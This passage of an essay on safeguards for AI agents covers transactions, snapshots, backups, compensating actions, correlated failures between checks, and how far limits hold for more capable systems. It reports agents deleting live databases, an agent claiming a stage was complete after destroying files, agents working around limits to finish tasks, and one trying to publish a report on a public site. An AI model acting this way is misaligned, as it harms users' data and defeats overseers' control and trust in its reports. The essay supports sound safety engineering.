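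The advantage shrinks if the agent is also pursuing a demanding goal. It then has a reason to look for actions that pass the filter but defeat the filter's purpose, a problem Carlsmith calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". The filter must also count for enough in the agent's decisions that the goal doesn't override it, but not so much that the agent becomes too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith thinks these problems are real, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in an AI smarter than people. He is more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, partly because people can also restrict its options. With fewer dangerous options available, the filter has fewer cases to get right.

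Carlsmith's argument concerns errors in what an agent wants, and it applies less well to errors in what the agent believes. An agent could firmly refuse to delete live data and still delete shop-1 because it thinks shop-1 is the test database. A filter that relied on less knowledge would work better here. If the agent refused to delete any database until the user had confirmed its exact name, it wouldn't have to know which one was live.

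## How can mistakes be caught and undone?

An agent that asks its user to confirm a database's exact name will still delete the wrong database if the user confirms the wrong name. Since some mistakes get past every limit, a safe system also needs ways to notice them and repair the damage. People who build databases, spacecraft and power stations have worked on this for decades. They try changes on a copy, keep backups where the same failure can't damage them, pair each operation with another that compensates for it, look for errors early, use independent checks, fall back to a reduced but safe mode, and rehearse recovery. Each method has a version for AI agents.

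### Trying changes on a copy

Databases group changes into *transactions*. A transaction either commits, which makes all its changes permanent together, or rolls back, which cancels them all. If a program crashes while moving an order from one table to another, the database rolls back the move instead of keeping half of it.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The task commits only if its result meets specified conditions. Otherwise, the system cancels or compensates for everything the agent did.

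In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the agent changes files in a shadow copy of its workspace, where only it can see the changes. Its messages and requests to other services wait in an outbox. Before anything takes effect, the system checks the changes and the waiting messages together. If they pass, it updates the real files and sends the messages; otherwise, it discards the changes and messages.

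In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside the permitted folder but would have deleted more files than a set threshold allowed, so the system discarded the deletions before they reached the real files. The system stopped all 45 risky workflows in the test, while safeguards modelled on existing ones stopped 14. When someone had to approve an action in each workflow, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

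The developers built those 45 workflows themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other mistakes. A shadow copy gives a check more information, but the check still needs a rule that covers the mistake. The shop agent's request to delete the live database would wait in the outbox and then pass, unless someone had written a rule such as "never delete a database that received an order today".

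In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) tried a simpler design that copies the workspace before each risky command and restores it if the command fails. It restored the workspace in all 20 tests. The copying increased the time for a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, or 39%, although the paper gives the overhead as 14.5%. The bigger weakness is that the system restores the workspace only if the command returns an error. If an agent deleted the wrong files without causing an error, the system would discard the copy and the files would be lost.

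### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment. Restoring it brings back everything it covers, and nobody has to work out which command did the damage.

Copying a whole system before every action used to be too slow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that a typical step by a coding agent changed only about 0.005% of the files and 12% of the memory in use, so their system saves only the changes. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds, which fits into the time the agent spends waiting for the model, and restoring takes about 2. In their tests, saving and restoring took up 39–51% of the running time with earlier methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox. They designed it for agents that try many solutions and back out of the bad ones, but it is also fast enough to take a snapshot before every action.

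A snapshot has to cover everything that matters. Programmers often use Git, the version control program, to undo changes. Chen and colleagues had an agent make scripted mistakes, then restored the files with Git. The work could not continue in any of the 15 trials, because Git restores only the files it tracks, and a median of 73 differences remained. Their own system left no differences, and the work continued in all 15 trials.

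Undoing a mistake also requires restoring the agent's context, the text it works from. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point when it judges that it is stuck. The system restores the files and the context together, then adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 88%. From 50 runs that had already failed, agents recovered in 30% of cases when they could rewind and in 8% when they carried on without rewinding.

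Agents with only part of the rewind system did worse than agents that couldn't rewind at all, which succeeded 62% of the time. Success was 44% when the system restored the context but not the files, which left the agent remembering a workspace that no longer existed. It was 51% when the system left out the note, probably because agents repeated their mistakes.

A snapshot can restore files that an agent can't recreate. In one of the tasks, the agent had to fix a software library without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid files. An agent that carried on made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started again from scratch got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library. Only the agent that rewound to just before the bad command recovered the original files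 and kept its repairs.

AgentRewind covers only the workspace folder, so it can't undo a request to another company's server, such as the one the shop's agent sent.

### Keeping backups out of reach

A backup is a snapshot stored separately from the original data. Long before AI agents, computer operators kept tapes in separate buildings in case of fire. Protecting backups from an agent means storing them where its credentials don't work. At PocketOS, the deletion that destroyed the live data also erased the backups the founder knew about.

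The time between backups determines how much work a restore loses. If the shop copies its database once a night and mistakes are equally likely at any hour, a restore loses 12 hours of orders on average. Hourly copies would cut this to 30 minutes. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends further techniques from databases and file systems, including a journal that records every operation before it happens. The shop could then restore last night's copy, replay today's orders from the journal up to the deletion, and lose almost nothing.

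Backups also expire. If the shop keeps seven nightly copies and an agent has been entering wrong prices for ten days, every copy contains wrong prices. Keeping a few older copies, such as one a month, costs little and lets the shop recover from errors that nobody notices for weeks.

### Compensating for what can't be restored

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes only in systems that the snapshot's owner controls. Suppose the shop's agent pays a supplier twice. The shop can restore its database to the state before the second payment, but the supplier still has the money. Restoring the database also makes things worse, because the shop's records no longer show the second payment.

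The shop needs a *compensating action*, which is a new operation that makes up for the old one. It asks the supplier for a refund. Both payments and the refund appear in the bank's records. The shop was also short of money for a few days and may have paid a fee. A message is even harder to undo. The shop can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first message and may have acted on it.

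Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) gave this method its standard form in *SAGAS*. To keep long database transactions from holding up shorter ones, they proposed splitting each long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and giving each step a compensating transaction. If the saga can't finish, the database runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* adds a reason for compensation that applies directly to agents' mistakes. Standard database recovery can't undo a committed transaction, even if people later discover that it should never have happened.

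| | Restoring a snapshot | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Returns a system to an earlier state | Adds a change that offsets the mistake |
| What it needs | A copy from before the mistake, and control of the system | A known counter-operation, and details such as a booking number |
| Correct work done since | Lost, unless a journal can replay it | Kept |
| Effects on other people | Unchanged | Partly offset |
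| What remains afterwards | Nothing, within the system it covers | A record of both actions, and perhaps a fee |

Sagas are harder to write for agents, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes and a programmer can't list the compensations in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a log of the agent's steps. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but fails to book a car. The software first retries the car, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it reads the log backwards, cancels the hotel and then the flight, and reports the cancellations to the agent. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

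An older system, SagaLLM, uses a language model to write the plan and find the compensations. Perera and colleagues object that the model can get these wrong, and that unexpected events can trigger repeated, compute-heavy replanning. They report that on complex problems their own system did 1.5 to 8 times better, and sometimes more, in both running time and the amount of text the model had to process. However, if their system finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because some tools, such as one that sends email, have no compensation but do have permanent side effects.

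### Undo systems for agents

The idea of a general undo for agents goes back at least to *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so a system could let the agent act first and let the user reverse the outcome. For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. It can hold a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees the undo but slows other users down. It can also have a language model write a reverse command and test it on a small imitation database, though this undo depends on the model. Where no undo exists, GoEX limits which services the agent can reach, which the paper calls "damage confinement". The paper presents a design and gives no recovery rates.

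*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. According to *POLAR* (2026), one of these agents only undoes actions the others have taken. It keeps a list of those actions, and a severity score determines whether the system keeps or reverses each batch. *STRATUS* reports a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents on two sets of test faults.

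*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. File edits and refundable bookings happen immediately, and the system compensates for them if the task fails. Some local changes wait until the task commits. Emails and money transfers also wait, and the agent gets a reply that its request is queued.

The test used tasks set up to fail after the agent had asked to send an email, so the email should never have gone out. Each method was tested on 500 such cases.

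| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Compensation after failure | 80% |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 40% |
| Holding emails until the task commits | 0% |
| Holding, but with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 60% |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to use such a system. The system's protection depends on a person having labelled every tool correctly, and the tool that wiped the comparison website looked like a harmless comparison. Holding an email helps only if the task fails or a check catches the problem. If the agent addresses the email to the wrong customer, completes the task, and no check catches the mistake, the system sends it.

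Atomix had a smaller advantage in recovering from ordinary faults. When 30% of tool calls failed at random, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer service tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind, and agents that returned to a checkpoint completed 16. Most other methods completed no more than two.

### Noticing the error

People can only undo a mistake they know about. Engineers often give a machine a *watchdog timer*, which restarts the machine if its program stops sending a regular signal. The timer works without identifying the fault. Similarly, an alarm that goes off when the shop receives no orders for five minutes shortens the correction delay whatever the cause.

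An agent's own report is an unreliable way to detect its mistakes. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini command-line agent lost a user's files while reorganising them. Its command to create a new folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then moved the files one by one into the missing folder, which destroyed them, checked that the original folder was empty and reported this stage complete. A program that checked whether the new folder existed before the agent moved any files would have prevented the loss. When the user asked for the files back, the agent searched for the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that agents may be unfit to repair their own mistakes, since the confusion that caused the mistake also affects the repair.

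Sometimes the reply doesn't show whether an action happened. For example, a payment company may take the money and then lose its connection before it can confirm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this problem. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when everything worked. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. A simple rule of trying again repeated the action in 53% of trials, for example by charging the customer twice.

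The remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to each request. If the server receives the same label again, it doesn't repeat the action. Keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for bank transfers. They had no effect when the server ignored them. The main study used two small language models, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models had the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

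### When two checks fail together

Aircraft carry several flight computers so that one can fail without endangering the flight. For the same reason, two programs could check each of an agent's risky actions. If each check misses 1% of harmful actions and the misses are independent, both checks miss 1% of 1%, or one harmful action in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading database name that makes both checks miss the same harmful action. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Such failures alone let through 0.1% of harmful actions. The other misses, 0.9% for each check, coincide by chance in about 0.008% of cases. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 in 10,000, roughly ten times the figure for independent checks.

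Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula:

both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks that always miss together. If both miss rates are 1% and r is 0.1, the chance that both checks miss is 0.109%.

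A third check hardly helps if it shares the weakness. Three independent checks would miss one harmful action in a million, but three that share the weakness would still miss about one in a thousand. The company would do better to remove the weakness.

Independence is hard to get even when people work separately. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program on their own, then ran a million tests. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

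Language models share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. If two checks each missed 1% of harmful actions and their misses were that closely correlated, about 0.77% of harmful actions would get past both. The second check would catch less than a quarter of what the first let through. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

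Taking a majority vote among models doesn't reliably catch mistakes, because models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer to nearly every question, including most of those the vote got wrong.

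Buying a second model from another company may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. These models made many errors, so about half of the overlap came from chance. For checks that miss only 1%, chance overlap is tiny and correlation accounts for nearly all the shared misses, so using different model families should matter more.

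Giving the second check different information is more promising. Two language models that read the name "shop-1" can both wrongly conclude that it belongs to a test database. A short program that looks up the time of the latest order can't make that mistake, because it never uses the name. It could still fail if, for instance, the developers send made-up orders to the test database.

### Safe modes and rehearsals

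When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. This *safe mode* protects the spacecraft while engineers work out what happened. An agent can similarly be switched to read-only access. If the shop's alarm goes off, software can cancel the agent's permission to change anything but still let it read logs and help staff find the cause.

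Stopping an agent isn't always safe, for instance when it is halfway through moving customer records. Designers have to decide beforehand where the agent may stop, and what should happen to a job that can't safely stop where it is.

People don't know whether a backup works until they try to restore it. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for software developers, deleted the data on the company's main database server, thinking it was the secondary one. According to GitLab's account, the regular backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. Trying to restore a backup would have revealed the problem at once, but nobody had done so recently. The company recovered most of the data from a copy that the engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

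### Can safeguards make a system less safe?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safeguards can cause accidents as well as prevent them. He was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that people have no time to intervene. Perrow thought that small failures in such systems would eventually combine into a serious accident, whatever the operators did. An extra safeguard is another part that can fail, and it makes the system harder to understand and can tempt people to run it faster.

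One of Perrow's cases is the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit. Its builders added a piece of metal late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 the piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Recovery systems for agents have the same drawback. They need permission to change anything they may have to restore. Chen and colleagues' system has about 14,400 lines of code and its own database, and a fault in it could affect every task that passes through it. In Mohammadi and colleagues' email test, one wrong label let most of the emails out, while the people relying on the system would have thought they were safe.

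Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, gave a more hopeful account. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that ran dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents. In these *high-reliability organisations*, crews trained constantly and several people watched the same operation. Even a junior sailor could stop landings on a carrier, and commanders praised people who reported their own mistakes. On this view, redundancy works if the people involved keep looking for problems.

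The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. In one case, a bomber was circling an early-warning radar in Greenland as a backup in case the radar's communications failed. It crashed nearby in 1968 with nuclear weapons on board. The Berkeley cases may also owe some of their success to looser coupling. A carrier can wave off a landing aircraft, and controllers leave enough space between aircraft to correct their own errors.

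Companies that use agents can usually choose how tightly to couple their systems, which nuclear engineers often can't. A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final gives people time to catch a mistake and is easy to understand. A third language model that reviews the second's decisions adds complexity without adding time, and probably shares some of its errors. Perrow's argument therefore counts more against adding more automatic reviewers than against delays and backups. The Berkeley research suggests treating a refused request as a near miss worth investigating, rather than as proof that the system is safe.

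### The test environment again

Suppose the shop never issued the narrower credential, and the agent again asks the server to delete shop-1, the live database. The table shows what each measure would do if it were the first to work.

| Measure | What happens | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on a copy | The agent deletes shop-1 in a copy of the whole system. A test purchase there fails, so the real deletion never runs. | Nothing |
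| Independent check | A program finds that shop-1 received an order two minutes ago and blocks the request. | Nothing |
| Delayed deletion | The server takes shop-1 offline but keeps the data for seven days. An alarm goes off when orders stop, and staff switch it back on. | Some minutes of sales |
| Backup with a journal | Staff restore last night's copy and replay today's orders. | Some hours of sales |
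| Backup alone | Staff restore last night's copy. | Some hours of sales and today's orders |

The first two measures stop the harm. The independent check takes far fewer resources, since it uses one database query, while the trial needs a copy of the entire shop. Both work because they test what the database does, regardless of its name. Without the test purchase, the trial would show only that the deletion succeeds.

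No compensating action can bring back the deleted orders, because creating a new database doesn't recreate them. But the shop will need compensating actions for any customers who paid in the last seconds before the deletion, after the final journal entry. Staff would have to compare the payment company's records with the restored orders, then add or refund any that are missing.

The alarm should also put the agent into read-only mode. An agent that learns it has deleted the wrong database may try to help, perhaps by setting up an empty shop-1 so that the website works again. New orders would then go into a database that staff are about to overwrite.

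The company can find out how long all this takes by rehearsing it on shop-2, the old test environment. Nobody needs its database, so staff can time themselves deleting it and restoring it from the backup, then delete it for good.

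## When are limits and recovery not enough?

The shop is an easy case. Its one agent does small jobs, someone would notice a lost database within minutes, the owner knows which data matter, and staff can rehearse the worst case on a spare copy. Limits and recovery protect less when any of these conditions is missing.

### Work with high stakes

Sometimes the action that could cause harm is also the one that makes the agent useful. If a limit caps the stakes per decision, ρ, at $10, the best decision can be worth at most $10 more than the worst. An agent under this limit can tidy a power station's maintenance records, but it can't shut down a $5 million turbine in time to save it.

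Engineers can often keep the benefit of an action by letting the agent take it in only one direction. Suppose a needless turbine shutdown costs $20,000 and a necessary one saves $5 million. An agent that may stop the turbine, but not start it or silence its alarms, can save the $5 million and loses only $20,000 each time it stops the turbine needlessly. This works as long as somebody else still watches the turbine. If the owner dismisses the night operator because the agent performs well, the agent's failure to order a necessary shutdown will cost $5 million.

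People can also make the final decisions themselves and give the agent only the work that needs speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real jobs need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools while people control the whole system.

Neither limits nor recovery helps when every option is dangerous and there is no time to ask a human. If a region has one rescue helicopter, sending it to the wrong accident can lead to as many deaths as not sending it at all. Safety then depends on how reliably the agent makes the right decision. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded in March that even the most capable models could not be trusted to work unsupervised where their failures would cause harm. Newer models are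 more consistent, but even GPT-6 Astra has only a 47% chance of passing a business task 20 times in a row, which is far too low for a rescue service.

### Harm in small pieces

Christiano, who introduced the low-stakes setting, accepted that it could still end in disaster. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even there, AI could do enormous harm if people didn't understand what the steps were doing.

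Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes to the shop's software, and each one makes the software 0.1% harder to work on. Nobody would reject a change for that, but together the changes make the software about 2.7 times as hard to work on (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰). The shop could have undone any one of them when it was made, but by the time anyone notices the problem, later changes depend on earlier ones, and the last version that a person fully understood may be two years old.

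Retraining helps only if somebody can tell which changes were bad. In an essay on giving AI safe motives, Carlsmith writes that overseers may not notice when they can no longer judge an AI's work, and may then start rewarding bad behaviour.

The best answer is to monitor the outcome rather than each decision. The shop could record how long a standard repair takes and investigate if the time keeps rising. But somebody has to choose the right measure and then trace the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that they should have said more clearly that resilience also matters for such diffuse risks.

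That acknowledges the problem but doesn't solve it. Google DeepMind's plan treats slow harm separately from mistakes, partly because people have plenty of time to respond, but that time helps only if they notice something is wrong.

### One mistake, many copies

A cap on each agent's losses doesn't cap the total across all agents. Suppose 10,000 shops run copies of the same model, and each shop limits its agent to $1,000 of refunds a day. Each day, each agent has a 1% chance of misreading the refund policy and wasting the full $1,000.

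| How the agents err | Average daily loss | What the shops experience |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $100,000 | On nearly every day, between 70 and 130 shops lose $1,000 each |
| All together | $100,000 | On 99 days in 100, nobody loses anything. On the other day, they lose $10 million |

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they run the same model but deal with different customers. If n agents each err with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the number of shops affected varies from day to day with a standard deviation of:

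√(np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r))

This is about 10 shops if errors are independent, but about 315 if their correlation is only 0.1. Adding shops doesn't average out the shared part of the risk.

Many agents making the same mistake at once can also overwhelm recovery. Railway took more than a day to find out whether it could recover PocketOS's data, and would probably have taken much longer if thousands of customers had asked at the same time.

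Narayanan and Kapoor consider an extreme case where an agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They accept that this could happen but see such a concentration of power as the bigger problem, and they want many different organisations to control AI. They compare dependence on one model to the dominance of Windows in the 2000s, which let malicious programs spread widely. Using different models may help less with mistakes, though, because models from different developers share many of their errors.

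A limit on the total would be more dependable. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Similarly, a payment company could pause automatic refunds if the total across all its shops reached twice the usual level. The model's developer could also release each new version to 1% of shops first, which would limit the first day's loss to $100,000. These measures largely answer the objection, but only a company that can see all the copies can apply them. Even a careful shop owner cannot know that her agent is one of 10,000 making the same error.

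### Dangers nobody foresaw

Regulators adopted those circuit breakers only after the crash showed they were needed. A limit usually depends on somebody first recognising the danger, and experts can miss one even in their own field. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

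A team that blocks every command it hasn't approved doesn't have to anticipate all the harmful ones, but it can still approve an action without knowing its full effect. People did this with the Castle Bravo nuclear test, and a busy developer might do it with "migrate diff".

Safety margins and backups can work even when nobody has foreseen the cause of an accident. A larger exclusion zone around Castle Bravo would have protected people even though the designers were wrong about lithium. But someone has to guess how large the margin should be, and preparing for an explosion twice the expected size would not have been enough. For data the choice is easy, because a complete copy elsewhere covers almost every way of losing the original. The objection is therefore weak for the shop's database but strong for an AI doing new scientific research, where nobody may know how bad the worst result could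 be.

### Systems far more capable than people

People's foresight becomes less reliable as agents get better at finding solutions that people overlook. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that restricting a superintelligent agent's actions "may be quite difficult". They cite a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program's design used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this design in a simulation with only the features that seemed relevant.

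Developers can't simply leave out the dangerous abilities either, because a general system has no separate module for each skill. For the same reason, Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, is skeptical of proposals to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion".

Tests in 2026 showed that current agents sometimes work around a limit to finish a task. An agent can also cause harm just by looking for another way to help. When an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it.

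Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability isn't the same as power, because people can still decide what a system controls, however capable it is. They consider limiting an AI's power more promising than trying to ensure that an AI with great power will always use it well. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence think the opposite.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. They agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. But the *AI 2027* writers expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

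Tests on today's agents can't settle that disagreement. A server will reject an invalid credential however capable the agent is, but a much more capable agent might find a route that nobody thought to guard. Restriction is therefore a sound defence against mistakes by agents like today's, but it is unproven for far more capable systems. This is one reason researchers also want agents that accept correction.

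### Behaviour that nobody can test

If limits might fail, safety depends partly on the agent rejecting dangerous options that are open to it. Carlsmith calls the difficulty of ensuring this "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI on *safe inputs*, situations in which even its worst response would not be catastrophic. But they most need to know what it will do on *dangerous inputs*, where it could cause a catastrophe. They can't test this directly, because a failed test could be catastrophic. They have to infer it from behaviour on safe inputs, and they may not be able to recover if they are wrong.

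Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI that seizes power, but the same problem applies to mistakes. The shop can delete and restore its test database as often as it likes, but a country can't keep blacking out its cities to see how an agent would handle a failing power grid.

One of Carlsmith's examples shows when such an inference is reasonable. Suppose an AI could do most tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, and its developers train it not to press the button. They want to know whether it will obey when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of three other teams out of the training and then test the AI on them. If it doesn't press the button in those tests, it very probably won't with Dolphins fans either, because fans of different teams are much alike.

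Whatever makes a situation dangerous, such as access to much greater power, could also change how an AI behaves, even if it has never tried to deceive anyone. A million successful tests in safe situations would show that failures are rare in similar situations, but might reveal little about how the AI would behave in dangerous ones.

There are also fewer safe inputs as AI becomes more capable. An AI that was good enough at hacking would be dangerous to run on most computer networks, so there would be few places to test it safely. Limits help because an AI with fewer options is safe to test in more situations.

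Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, and an AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He advises developers not to increase an AI's abilities and its dangerous options at the same time, since new abilities are likely to change its behaviour in less predictable ways. A company following this advice would test a new model under tight limits before giving it the old model's access. This makes the step into dangerous situations smaller, but some uncertainty remains.

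### Can caution keep pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be slow to give AI important work. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as their risk of committing a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand their trials. They likewise argue that an AI that took commands too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

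For the harm that still gets through, they rely on resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems and mandatory accident reporting.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of AI adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, often without their hospital deciding that they should. The figure shows how easily people can bypass an institution's caution, though not that medicine has handed control to AI, since the doctors still made the final decisions.

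The accidents with coding agents are stronger evidence against relying on gradual adoption. Neither the Replit agent nor the PocketOS agent had to work reliably on less important data before it could reach live data. But Replit and Railway improved their safeguards afterwards, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and learning from accidents in this way works well when the accidents are small enough to recover from.

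In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' efforts on resilience underwhelming. They still prefer resilience to strict controls on who may have powerful AI, and now think it could keep pace if governments invested in it. But they don't expect a smooth transition by default, and they warn that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences. In the joint statement, they also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything is developed and put into use within a decade.

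### Pressure to loosen limits

People tend to loosen limits because the limits slow them down. Anthropic reports that in mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users with rules that let some commands run automatically was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were switching off permission checks altogether to avoid the constant requests.

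AI companies also encourage users to give agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) describes Anthropic's idea of a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI make similar arguments. All three companies profit when people use AI more. Anthropic's evidence included an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If its errors came at a constant rate, the model would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about four minutes.

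Such pressure isn't new. *AI Accidents*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that governments, businesses and militaries were preparing to put fragile AI into critical systems. Most earlier uses had been in areas such as advertising and news feeds.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators competed by neglecting safety, because other people suffered much of the harm. This competition ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. Caution seems to have been good for business in self-driving cars. Waymo expanded carefully and became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But these are only a few companies, and a car crash is unusually easy to trace to the company responsible. When PocketOS lost its database, much of the harm fell on rental firms that had not chosen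 the agent or its permissions.

### What record would justify loosening a limit?

A company can estimate how much evidence it needs before it removes an approval gate. With the earlier figures ($100,000 per wrongful deletion, $50 per review and 90% of wrongful requests caught), reviews are worth their cost as long as more than one request in 1,800 is wrong. Since an error-free run still allows a true error rate of three divided by the number of requests, the shop needs:

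error-free requests = 3 × share caught × harm per error ÷ cost per review

This comes to 5,400 error-free requests, which would take 54 years at 100 deletions a year. If a tested backup cut the loss from a wrongful deletion to $1,000, the shop would need only 54, or about six months. Better recovery can therefore justify giving the agent more freedom much sooner than good behaviour alone.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that future work resembles past work. The record should come from the same model with the same tools, and a new model should start a new record. It should include wrongful requests that the reviewer refused, because they show what the agent would have done without the gate. Someone also has to check later for wrongful requests that the reviewer missed. As in Utah's prescribing pilots, the company should set the conditions before it sees the results.

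Replacing a weak safeguard with a better one requires less evidence. Anthropic only had to show that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than users who approve nearly everything, not that it catches all of them. Such evidence is a good reason to replace careless approval with auto mode, but not to remove checks altogether. Anthropic has designed auto mode never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside destination.

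For the largest risks, a long enough error-free record may be impossible to obtain. If one mistake could cost $1 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the company would need 54 million requests without an error. Unless it had another kind of evidence, such as a proof that covers the case, it would have to keep the limit or reduce the possible loss.
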